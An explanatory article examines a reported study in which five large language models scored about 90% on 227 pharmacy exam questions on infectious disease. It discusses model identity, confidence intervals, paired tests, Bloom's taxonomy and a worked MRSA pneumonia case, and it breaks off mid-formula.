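# Five AI models and 227 pharmacy exam questions on infectious disease: what a score of about 90% means

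## The study and what it found

In November 2026 the news site News-Medical reported a study in which five large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answered 227 pharmacy exam questions about infectious disease. On average the models got about 90% of the questions right. The highest score was 91.2%, for a model listed in the results as ChatGPT-4o-mini. Accuracy was lower in medicinal chemistry (how a drug's chemical structure determines what it does) and clinical microbiology (identifying disease-causing microbes and the drugs that work against them). It was also lower on questions with images and on higher-order questions, which ask students to apply or weigh facts, often in a patient case, rather than only recall them.

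Yesil (2026), a medical doctor who writes about AI in health care, gives these figures in a short blog post, *AI Models Flunk Complex Pharmacy Exam Questions*, published six days after the News-Medical report. He does not name the paper, its authors, their institution or the journal, and he identifies only one of the five models, ChatGPT-4o-mini. The main result is clear enough, but the post leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge it.

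### Large language models

An LLM is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces answers in ordinary language. For most of its training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right fragment more probable. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing it. Unless someone connects the model to a search engine or a database, it cannot look anything up during an exam and relies on what those numbers retain from training.

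Hospitals used other kinds of AI on infections before LLMs arrived. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*, a review, contrasts LLMs with those older systems, each of which does a single job. An LLM takes and returns free text, so engineers don't need to choose and prepare the variables first. Users can steer it with instructions or extra documents without retraining it, and the most recent models also work with images. Exam tests are easy to run on LLMs because anyone can paste in a question that a teacher wrote for students and get an answer.

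### Infectious disease in a pharmacy degree

The PharmD, or Doctor of Pharmacy, is the professional degree for pharmacists in the United States and some other countries. *DrugRAG* (2025), a paper on improving LLMs' answers to pharmacy questions, describes the North American Pharmacist Licensure Examination (NAPLEX) as the standard licensing exam for graduates. Students take many course exams before the NAPLEX. University of Arizona Health Sciences, for example, describes exams from a first-year PharmD course on nonprescription medicines for complaints such as heartburn and allergies, and from a second-year course on cardiology, neurology and critical care. Yesil does not say whether the 227 questions came from a licensing exam, courses or a commercial question bank.

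Several subjects in the degree cover infectious disease, and penicillins show how those subjects connect. A penicillin molecule contains a ring of four atoms, the beta-lactam ring, which binds to enzymes that bacteria need to build their cell walls. Some bacteria make an enzyme that breaks the ring open and disables the drug. Medicinal chemistry covers these mechanisms, and in an exam students may have to identify from a drawing of a molecule which part gives the drug its effect, or which change would protect it from the bacterial enzyme. Pharmacology covers the drug's effects more broadly, including side effects and interactions with other drugs.

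Clinical microbiology starts with a sample from a patient. The laboratory identifies the microbe, partly from its shape and the colour it turns with a standard stain, and then tests which drugs stop it growing. The student has to be able to read the laboratory's report. Pharmacokinetics covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and gets rid of a drug. Most penicillins leave the body through the kidneys, so a patient with failing kidneys often needs a lower dose.

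Choosing a treatment draws on all of these subjects, since the right drug for the microbe may be wrong for a patient who is allergic to it. A question about such a patient is a typical higher-order question, while "Which structure in the bacterium does penicillin attack?" is a recall question. Yesil doesn't reproduce any of the 227 questions, so their difficulty is hard to judge.

Questions that reach a practising specialist can be much harder than those on a student exam. Conan MacDougall, an infectious diseases pharmacist, and his co-authors wrote 100 questions to represent the "difficult, cutting-edge" ones that his specialty answers, and put them to ChatGPT, as he describes in UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Preparing Pharmacy Students to Lead in the Age of AI*. The 227 questions, by contrast, came from exams.

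### How the scoring works

A multiple-choice question has one correct option (sometimes more) and several wrong ones, called distractors. The answer key lists the options that the examiners count as correct. Accuracy, the measure behind the 91.2%, is the share of questions for which the model chose the answer in the key. *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance* used the same measure for six LLMs on 219 critical-care questions from PharmD courses at two colleges. Each of those questions had four options, so blind guessing would yield an accuracy of about 25%.

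The measure is easy to apply but rather coarse. A model gets full marks for the right letter even if its explanation is wrong, and no marks for a defensible choice that the examiners did not foresee. Any mistake in the answer key also makes the score less accurate. In *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, which compared ChatGPT with 41 medical students at Dankook University in South Korea, a professor checked the exam questions beforehand and found no errors. Yesil does not say whether anyone checked the 227 questions.

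The studies also differ in question format. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, used 480 practice questions for the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam, including matching questions, case analyses and questions with several right options. Questions with several right options are harder to guess, so 90% on them would be a stronger result than 90% on questions with a single answer. Yesil refers only to multiple-choice tests and does not give the number of options.

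### The numbers

The top model's score of 91.2% on 227 questions means 207 right answers and 20 wrong ones, if it answered each question once. If the five models averaged exactly 90%, the other four averaged 89.7%, about three questions fewer than the top model, and none of them could have scored below 85%. The top model's lead over the other four's average is smaller than the margin of error on a single score.

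Yesil writes that performance "dropped sharply" on higher-order questions, clinical microbiology, medicinal chemistry and images, but gives no figure for any of them. ChatGPT-4o-mini made 20 errors in all, which limits how far its accuracy can have dropped in a given category. Even if all 20 errors fell in one category of *n* questions, its accuracy there would be (*n* − 20)/*n*, which is 50% for 40 questions, 80% for 100 and about 87% for 150. So the model may have done very badly on a small group of questions, perhaps those with images. But if higher-order questions made up half of the set, it got at least 82% of them right, which is hard to reconcile with the word "flunk" in Yesil's title.

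The categories may also overlap. A question that shows a chemical structure and asks how the drug would behave in a particular patient counts as a medicinal chemistry question, an image question and a higher-order question. A dozen hard questions of that kind could lower the scores in all three categories, and the three low scores would then reflect a single weakness. Settling this would require the results for each combination of subject, format and question type.

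Yesil concludes that LLMs can help students with recall but are not ready to make unsupervised decisions about patients, and that health care institutions must require human oversight. He does not separate his conclusions from those of the researchers, and he reports no limitations that they stated. He calls the findings retrospective, which usually means that researchers used existing material, in this case presumably old exam questions. He also writes that the findings prove that exam performance is a poor guide to readiness for practice. That may well be true, but the study as he describes it cannot prove it, because the models only answered exam questions. Proving it would also require measuring how the same models perform in a pharmacy.

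### Gaps in the description of the test

Yesil gives no model versions, test dates, prompts or number of runs. A better-documented test gives some idea of how much this matters, though it can't show what happened in the 227-question study. Lin and Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, gave four chatbot set-ups 121 dermatology questions for US medical students. They pasted in each question without further instructions, opened a new chat every time, asked every question three times and counted the majority answer. A model they call ChatGPT-4o Mini gave 102, 104 and 104 right answers in the three runs, and 102 by majority, so the number of runs made little difference for that model.

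The treatment of missing answers mattered a lot more. One of the four set-ups was NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, with only a blank page uploaded. It often failed to pick an option. Lin and Cho report a score of 66.9% over all 121 questions and 77.8% over the 99 for which it picked an option in every run, a difference of about eleven points from the same set of answers. If any of the five models in the pharmacy study declined to answer, its score also depends on how the study counted missing answers.

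Researchers also handle images differently. Lin and Cho left out 57 questions because they had pictures. The Dankook researchers dropped the only image question in their exam, and the team behind the 219 critical-care questions turned images into text. The five models in the 227-question study evidently did face image questions, since Yesil reports that they struggled with chemical structures. He does not explain whether the models received the drawings or written descriptions of them, so a low score on image questions could reflect difficulty reading a drawing or difficulty reasoning from a description.

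Yesil also doesn't mention any students who answered the same questions. In the Dankook study, 41 students did, so readers could compare ChatGPT's score with theirs. Without such a group, readers can't tell whether 90% is well above what a pharmacy class would get, or about the same because the exam was easy.

### Which model is ChatGPT-4o-mini?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has two models with names similar to this one. GPT-4o mini is a small general-purpose model from July 2024. The other, o4-mini, is a reasoning model from April 2025, which means OpenAI trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. People easily confuse the names because they differ mainly in the order of one letter and one digit.

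Read literally, "ChatGPT-4o Mini" means GPT-4o mini, and usage elsewhere supports that reading. Lin and Cho used the label for tests they ran in December 2024, four months before o4-mini came out, so they can only have meant GPT-4o mini. The 227-question study or the reports about it could still have the name wrong. The image questions don't help identify the model, because both GPT-4o mini and o4-mini accept images. An exact version name or a test date before April 2025 would settle the matter.

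Whether the model was GPT-4o mini or o4-mini affects how to read the weaker results. A higher-order question may require identifying the likely microbe, ruling out the drugs it resists, and then adjusting the dose to the patient. One would expect GPT-4o mini, a small model that answers more or less straight away, to lose marks on such questions. The same drop would be more surprising for o4-mini, which OpenAI built for problems with several steps. GPT-4o mini seems the more likely of the two, but not by enough to settle the question.

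Either way, the model was old by the time the result reached the news. Researchers need months to collect and analyse a model's answers and write the paper, and peer review, revision and production take months more. AI companies keep releasing new models in the meantime, so a newly published study often covers models that have already been superseded.

Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai (2025) submitted *Performance Evaluation of 18 Generative AI Models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity)*, their study of a Japanese pharmacist exam, on 4 May 2025, and it was accepted on 31 July, so peer review alone took almost three months. Lin and Cho's study took about eighteen months from test to publication. The lag can also mean that a study compares models of different ages. *Enhancing medical education with AI* (Bakhsh and Ageely, 2026), a radiology study published three days before the News-Medical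 report, compared ChatGPT-4o with ChatGPT-5. If ChatGPT-4o-mini is indeed GPT-4o mini, the best score in the pharmacy study came from a small model that was already more than two years old.

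## How precise the 91.2% is and whether the five models differ

Whichever model scored 91.2% did so on one set of 227 questions. On another set of the same size and difficulty, it might have scored 89% or 93%. Sampling error is the difference between a model's score on a sample of questions and its accuracy over all the questions the sample represents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as random draws from a hypothetical, unseen "super-population" of questions.

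Teachers don't draw exam questions at random, but assuming they do works reasonably well for predicting how a model would do on next year's exam by the same teachers. The assumption is less reliable for an exam at another school, which may emphasize different drugs and microbes.

### A confidence interval for one score

A confidence interval is a range of values for the true accuracy that are compatible with the observed score. The usual level is 95%, which means that if researchers repeated the test with many fresh sets of questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

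The textbook 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a score *p* on *n* questions. For 91.2% on 227 questions, that gives 87.5% to 94.9%. The formula becomes unreliable when there are few questions or the score is close to 100%. For example, a model that gets everything right would have an interval of zero width, as if its true accuracy were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also settles on the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores, after simulating tests of up to 100 questions.

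The Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 207 right answers and 20 wrong ones, *p* is 0.9119 and *n* is 227. The top line becomes 0.9204 ± 0.0378, the bottom line is 1.0169, and the interval is about 86.8% to 94.2%. It reaches further below the score than above it, which makes sense for a score with so little room left at the top.

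This calculation assumes that the model answered each question once. If it answered each question five times, treating the 1,135 answers as separate questions would shrink the margin from about 3.7 points to 1.6. The smaller margin would be wrong, because five answers to one question are little evidence of how the model would do on other questions.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Pharmacy exams often attach several questions to one patient case, and a model that misinterprets the case may get them all wrong. When Miller adjusted for such groups on three existing tests, the standard error rose by 10% on one and tripled on another. Yesil does not say how many of the 227 questions shared a case, so 86.8% to 94.2% is probably the narrowest defensible interval.

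### Comparing two models on the same questions

Comparing two models by whether their intervals overlap discards useful information, because all five models presumably answered the same 227 questions. If the set happened to be easy, it was easy for all of them, and that luck cancels out of the difference between two scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two students, where a ten-point lead means more if both sat the same exam than if one sat last year's, which may have been easier.

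A paired comparison makes use of this by setting aside the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, because they don't show which model is better. McNemar's test is the standard paired comparison for right-or-wrong answers. Let *b* be the number of questions that only model A got right, and *c* the number that only model B got right. If the models are equally good, each of these *b* + *c* questions is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

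The following numbers are invented, since Yesil gives no results for individual questions. Model A has 207 right answers and model B has 203.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 195 | 12 |
| Model A wrong | 8 | 12 |

The comparison depends only on the 20 questions where the two models disagree, which split 12 to 8. Twenty coin tosses split at least that unevenly about half the time, so the exact p-value is about 0.50. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses this exact form of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximate form, which calculates (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), here 9/20 or 0.45, and also gives a p-value of about 0.50. Arawjo prefers the mid-p test, a slightly less cautious variant that counts the observed split at half weight. It gives 0.38, which is still far from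 significant. With 20 disagreements, the exact test would reach significance at a split of 15 to 5, which would put model B at 197 right answers, or 86.8%.

Twenty disagreements is a realistic number. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the difference between two models is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For models near 91% on 227 questions, that implies about 18 disagreements. A real comparison of similar size had a result much like the invented one. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test of 268 research questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.243.

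### How many questions a two-point gap requires

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good. The test may simply have been too small to reveal the difference. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two models with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ that answer separate samples of questions, the number of questions per model is roughly

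*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 91% and 89%, this gives about 3,500 questions per model, more than fifteen times as many as the study had.

Comparing two models question by question reduces the number of questions needed. If the models disagree on 8.8% of questions, as in the invented example, about 1,700 shared questions would be enough to detect a two-point gap. Miller's own example, with somewhat different assumptions, requires 969 questions to detect a three-point gap. At the 8.8% disagreement rate, 227 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about five and a half points or more.

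*PolyRoute* (2026), a test with 322 items, is one of the few tests of this size to calculate the smallest gap it could reliably detect. Its top five systems disagreed on only 3.6% of the items on average, so the smallest detectable gap among them was 3.6 points (at a stricter significance level of 1%). The largest actual gap between any two of them was 2.8 points.

### Answers that change between runs

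An LLM normally picks each fragment of its answer with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from the variation due to the choice of questions. The Wilson interval for a single run already allows for both, but you can't tell from a single run how much of the gap between two models comes from each.

A model's total can also stay nearly the same from one run to the next while many of its answers change. In a retest in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the model Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. The five models in the pharmacy comparison scored so close together that a few such changes could swap first and second place.

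Averaging several runs would make it much easier to detect differences between the models. In Wang's example of a 164-question programming test and a model with 50% accuracy, a difference between two models must reach about 11 points to be significant if their answers are treated as separate samples. Pairing the answers by question lowers that threshold to 8 points, and averaging runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain would differ for models near 90%, but Wang found that random variation in the answers usually adds more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

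Lin and Cho took the majority answer from three runs, which measures something slightly different from the accuracy a student gets by asking once. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right, its average score on that question will tend towards 70%, but at least two of three runs will be right 78% of the time. If the chance is 30%, a majority will be right only 22% of the time.

### Ten comparisons instead of one

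Comparing every pair of the five models takes ten tests. If all five models were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 40%. The tests share models and questions, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Holm's correction addresses this by setting stricter thresholds for the smallest p-values. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on until one misses its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing LLMs, applies the correction to every pair, so that a researcher can't test only the promising ones. Researchers can also start with one overall test of whether the models differ at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test for any number of models on one set of questions.

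Yesil reports no confidence intervals or statistical tests. The researchers may have calculated them, but it would not be unusual if they hadn't. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI tests in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Answer-key errors and scores near the maximum

No interval or p-value accounts for mistakes in the answer key. It is unclear how common such mistakes are in pharmacy exams. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, excluded four of the 400 questions in a 2019 Japanese medical exam as invalid. At the same 1% rate, two or three of the 227 questions would be invalid.

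A few questions with faulty answer keys or ambiguous wording would matter little for a model with 60% accuracy, but they could account for more than a tenth of the errors of a model that made only 20. If all five models know the right answer, a faulty key lowers every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. But on an ambiguous question the models may well choose different answers, and then the ranking depends partly on which reading the examiner intended.

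High scores also create a ceiling effect: when most models get most questions right, few questions are left to tell them apart. At an average of 90%, the five models gave about 114 wrong answers in total. Even if each of those fell on a different question, all five models were right on about half of the set. The true share is probably much higher, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. In García-Hidalgo (2026), where the strongest models scored near the maximum on Spanish exams, all 12 set-ups were right on 668 of 828 questions (81%). With the same share here, about 44 questions would decide the ranking. A harder exam of the same length would separate the models better.

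### Small subject groups

The claims about weak subjects rest on even fewer questions. Yesil doesn't say how many of the 227 questions fell into each subject. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* divided 107 questions among seven subjects, with 8 to 25 questions in each. Dividing the pharmacy questions equally among seven subjects would put about 32 in each.

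Bowyer and colleagues argue that researchers should treat such sub-tasks separately, because the size of the whole test does not make the score on one part more precise. The table gives the Wilson interval for a model that scores 80% in groups of different sizes.

| Questions in the group | Right answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 54.8% to 93.0% |
| 30 | 24 | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 60 | 48 | 68.2% to 88.2% |
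| 100 | 80 | 71.1% to 86.7% |

A model that scores 80% on 15 questions could have a true accuracy well above its overall score of 91.2%, or not far above 50%.

Suppose that ChatGPT-4o-mini got 24 of 30 medicinal chemistry questions right (80%) and 183 of the other 197 (93%). Fisher's exact test, which is made for separate groups, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this difference. McNemar's test doesn't apply, because these are different questions for one model. The p-value of 0.03 would be significant if medicinal chemistry were the only subject that anyone had planned to test. If the researchers looked at seven subjects and then picked out the weakest, Holm's correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, so the difference would not be significant.

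Combining the five models' answers helps less than it seems to, because 150 answers to 30 questions still cover only 30 questions. If six of those questions are unusually hard, all five models may fail them, making the whole subject look weak. *PolyRoute* has about 26 items per language and doesn't rank systems by language, since even at a 25% rate of disagreement, ranking them would require a gap of 34 points.

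The weaknesses Yesil lists may still be real. A drop in a large group of questions, as the higher-order questions may have been, deserves more trust than a drop in a subject with few questions. Without the group sizes, readers can't tell which drops came from large groups.

### What "highest" can mean

ChatGPT-4o-mini chose the answer in the key more often than the other four models did on these 227 questions, so "highest" is accurate for this set. The reported scores can't support the broader claim that it is better at pharmacy questions about infectious disease in general. Wang points out that for some purposes only a fixed set of questions matters, such as a driving theory test with published questions. In those cases there is no sampling error, only variation between runs. Here the broader claim is the interesting one, because nobody needs a model to answer these 227 questions again.

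We can show this even without the question-by-question results, provided that each model answered once and the average of the five scores rounds to 90%. The other four models then averaged at least 202 right answers, and the best of them had at least 203, so the lead over second place was at most four questions. In the best case for the leader, it answered four questions correctly that the second-place model got wrong, and there were no questions where the reverse happened. Even then, the exact p-value is 0.125.

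The top model's lead is also about as large as chance alone would produce. If all five models had a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors overlapped as much as in the invented example, the highest of their scores would average about 91.6%, slightly above the 91.2% that the top model actually scored.

The highest- and lowest-scoring models may still really differ in accuracy. Yesil doesn't give the lowest score, but the 90% average means it can't be much below 85%, which would be about 13 questions behind the leader. A paired test on 227 questions has a fair chance of detecting a gap of that size.

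## Recall questions and questions that need reasoning

The meaning of the drop on higher-order questions depends on how examiners identify those questions. They often use Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that a committee led by the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom published in 1956. It has six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. A 2001 revision changed them to remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

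Schools often merge the six levels into fewer. South College School of Pharmacy requires teachers to label every exam question with one of three levels, according to *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions*. Tiemeier, Stacy and Burke (2011), in *Using Multiple Choice Questions Written at Various Bloom's Taxonomy Levels*, also used three levels at St. Louis College of Pharmacy. Their recall questions test a fact or a basic understanding of it. Application questions may involve a calculation or an interpretation, and analysis questions require the student to work out several steps.

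A question can describe a patient and still test only recall. In one example from *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education*, an obese 16-year-old has acute pancreatitis, and the student has to pick the most likely cause. The paper classes this question as pure recall. It puts another question two levels higher, about a 68-year-old man who has his third bout of gallbladder inflammation in two years and had a heart attack a month ago. The student has to choose the best treatment, which means judging whether and when to operate.

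Researchers who test LLMs sometimes define recall more broadly. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) counts applying standard medical knowledge correctly as recall, and reserves "clinical reasoning" for questions that require weighing a particular patient's details under uncertainty. By that definition, a routine dose calculation could be a recall question, even though the St. Louis study could class it as application.

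### How often raters disagree

Teachers are not very good at sorting questions by Bloom level. Karpen and Welch (2016), in *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, gave six sample questions to the teachers at a college of pharmacy, who chose the correct level only 46% of the time. Merging the six levels into three raised accuracy to 81.8%.

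Even with only two categories, people can disagree about where a question belongs. In *What faculty write versus what students see?* (Monrad, Bibler Zaidi and colleagues, 2021), students, teachers and assessment experts classified 90 questions as higher- or lower-order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.37 among teachers, 0.37 among students and 0.90 among assessment experts. So questions can be sorted consistently, but doing so seems to require specialists.

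Random sorting errors make the gap between recall and higher-order scores look smaller than it is. Suppose a model gets 96% of true recall questions right and 76% of true higher-order questions. If 15% of the questions in each group belong in the other, the measured scores will be 93% and 79%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

The correct level for a question also depends on who is answering it. Tiemeier and colleagues point out that an application question becomes a recall question if the teacher has already worked through the application in class. An LLM may have learned from thousands of worked cases in textbooks and journals, so it may answer from memory a question that a student has to reason through.

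### One fact, two questions

Daptomycin is an antibiotic that doesn't work in the lungs, because lung surfactant, the film that keeps the air sacs open, inactivates it. "Which antibiotic does lung surfactant inactivate?" is a recall question. The same fact can also be one step in a case, such as this invented one:

A man on a ventilator develops pneumonia, and the laboratory finds methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), a bacterium that resists most penicillin-like drugs. His kidney function has worsened over three days and his platelet count is normal. Should he get cefazolin, daptomycin, linezolid or vancomycin?

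Cefazolin is wrong because MRSA is resistant to it. The UK guideline, *Treatment of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA)*, rules out daptomycin for hospital-acquired pneumonia because lung surfactant inactivates it. Daptomycin is still a tempting distractor because it is a first-line drug for MRSA in the bloodstream, as *Treatment of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) Bacteremia* explains.

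That leaves vancomycin and linezolid. The American guideline by Kalil, Metersky and colleagues (2016), *Management of Adults With Hospital-acquired and Ventilator-associated Pneumonia*, recommends either. The choice depends on the patient, because long courses of vancomycin often harm the kidneys, while linezolid is more likely to lower the platelet count, according to *Pilot Study of Aerosolised Plus Intravenous Vancomycin in Mechanically Ventilated Patients*. Linezolid is therefore the better choice for this man. If he had healthy kidneys and a low platelet count, vancomycin would probably be better.

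### Why a model may do worse on the case

The case requires at least four facts, one about each drug. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of getting each fact right, the errors are independent, and any error leads to the wrong option. Its chance of solving the case is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The model would score about eight points lower on such cases than on recall questions, even if it made no reasoning errors. The real gap could be smaller, because a model that lacks a fact may still guess correctly.

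The model also has to identify which details matter. Exam cases often include normal test results and past illnesses that don't affect the answer. A model trained on text that often mentions MRSA pneumonia and vancomycin together might choose vancomycin without accounting for the patient's kidney function.

Sometimes the question is at fault. Without the kidney and platelet results, both guidelines would support two of the four options, but the answer key might list only one. This is less likely with a recall question, which usually has one answer that everybody accepts.

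### Working through the steps first

When an LLM gives only a letter, it has to work out all four facts in the computation that produces that letter. If it writes out its working first, it can use each conclusion it has written to produce the next. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (*Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, 2022) prompted models with "Let's think step by step". Experts examined the steps written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and found that it could often read the question, recall specialist knowledge and reason with it.

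Reasoning models work step by step without a special prompt. They attempt many problems with checkable answers during training, which makes the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The trained model may check each option in turn and go back when it finds a mistake. This should help most on questions with several steps. It helps less when a fact is missing or wrong. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that daptomycin works in the lungs may still choose the wrong drug after longer reasoning.

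### Two pharmacy tests of older models

The 219-question critical-care test, by a team from the University of Georgia and two other universities, shows a large gap between recall and application. *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance* classified 51 of the questions as recall and 168 as application, meaning that they required applying pharmacy knowledge to simple patient cases. The researchers asked each model every question five times. GPT-4, the best of the five standard models, averaged 87% on recall and 67% on application.

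The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4's answers. Adding "Let us think step by step" made almost no difference, but showing it five worked examples raised its overall accuracy from 71.5% to 77.4%. The standard prompt may have lowered the model's accuracy because it asked for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't improve the answer.

Student results were available for 120 of the questions. The best method, which combined worked examples with a majority vote over five runs, scored 93% on recall questions, compared with the students' 84%. On application questions it scored 68% (69% in the paper's results table), compared with the students' 80%. The averages imply that only about 25 to 30 of the 120 questions tested recall, so the model led by two or three questions on recall and trailed by about ten on application.

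The researchers suggest that LLMs see few application questions in training, whereas students practise them. They did not test this explanation.

*Head-to-head against AI, pharmacy students won* (University of Arizona Health Sciences, 2025) reports an even larger gap. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 210 questions from six exams and got 80% of the recall questions right but only 44% of the application questions. Its average exam score was 53, against 82 for the students. Brian Erstad, one of the researchers, said the model fell short where evidence is limited and judgement is required, a situation clinicians face all the time.

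Both tests used old models. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini a year before the Arizona press release came out. In *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models*, newer models scored higher on the same 1,181 critical-care questions. GPT-3.5 scored 72.7%, GPT-4o-mini 83.0% and GPT-4o 93.3%. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the gap between recall and application narrowed.

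### Later models

*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026) does report scores by question type for later models. Its 32,603 questions come from French medical exams, and each is labelled "understanding" or "reasoning". The table gives results for multiple-choice questions with one right answer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are reasoning models, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are not.

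| | Understanding | Reasoning | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 54.6% | 10.4 |
| o3 | 74.8% | 70.6% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 58.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 63.8% | 5.3 |

The reasoning models did better than the others on both kinds of question, and the improvement was largest on questions that need reasoning. The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and V3 is more informative, because the company built both on the same base model. The reasoning models still scored lower on reasoning questions than on recall questions. This gap was wider on short-answer questions, at 8.3 points for o3 and 13.7 for GPT-4o.

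All the percentages in the table are low partly because Bazoge removed every multiple-choice question that any of three small models could answer, which left only hard ones in the test. A medical expert who checked 150 test questions also found 20 with a wrong or outdated answer or too little information. GPT-4o assigned the labels, which are fairly reliable by comparison. A manual check of 858 questions found 8.4% mislabelled.

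*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models did consistently worse on questions that required complex reasoning. These made up only 32.8% of the questions it drew from 11 biomedical tests. One of the models was o4-mini, so a drop on higher-order questions would be unsurprising even if "ChatGPT-4o-mini" in the pharmacy study was really o4-mini.

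*Identifying Features of LLM-Resistant Exam Questions* (2025) is a study from Sofia University in Bulgaria of what makes a question hard for LLMs but not for students. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o and a DeepSeek model screenshots of questions from three online exams in pharmacognosy, the study of medicines from plants and other natural sources. Since each student gets a random selection of questions, they simulated 100,000 versions of each exam from the models' recorded answers. Students scored about 15 points higher than ChatGPT on average in the first two exams and about three points lower in the third.

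The models tended to do badly on questions at high Bloom levels, questions with images, and questions where one answer depended on another. But the third exam, the only one where ChatGPT came out ahead, had the highest share of questions at high Bloom levels, at 38.5% compared with 25.7% and 11.3% in the other two. The researchers think that easy questions carried too many points in that exam. Either way, the Bloom level alone did not predict how well the models did. The study also can't show whether a reasoning model does better on such questions, because the paper calls the DeepSeek model V3 in one place and R1 in another.

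### Does a lower score mean that models can't reason?

Students do worse on higher-order questions too. In St. Louis, 168 students averaged 73.1% on recall, 70.2% on application and 60.1% on analysis. Ray, Rudolph and Daugherty (2025) reviewed 24 studies in *Bloom's taxonomy in health professions education* and also found lower scores on higher-order questions. People don't usually take this to mean that students can't reason. The gap between recall and analysis in St. Louis fell from 20 points to 2 over three successive courses, so its size also depends on the material and on practice.

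A gap much larger than the students' gap on the same questions is a better sign of a weakness specific to models. In the Georgia study, the gap was about 24 points for the best method and 4 for the students, which is decent evidence that GPT-4 had particular trouble with application questions. MediQAl's results don't include students, so o3's gap of four points may be no larger than students' would be.

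Comparisons can also be confounded when two groups of questions differ in more than the feature of interest. Higher-order questions are usually longer and may have more images. Among MediQAl's questions with one right answer, 83% of the reasoning questions come with a patient case, compared with 19% of the understanding questions. The cases average about 100 words.

Suppose a model answers 95% of short questions and 80% of long ones correctly, regardless of their cognitive level.

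| | Short questions | Long questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recall questions | 80 | 20 | 92% |
| 100 higher-order questions | 20 | 80 | 83% |

The nine-point gap comes entirely from length. Comparing short questions with short and long with long would make it disappear.

The Arizona results may have this problem. ChatGPT scored 45% on questions about patient cases and 74% on the rest, close to its scores on application and recall questions. The overall score of 51% implies that about four fifths of the questions tested application and about four fifths involved patient cases. If these were mostly the same questions, the results can't show whether the model struggled with applying knowledge or with reading cases.

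A regression can separate such features if they don't overlap completely. For right-or-wrong answers, the usual choice is logistic regression:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*H* + *b*₂*L* + *b*₃*I* + *b*₄*D*

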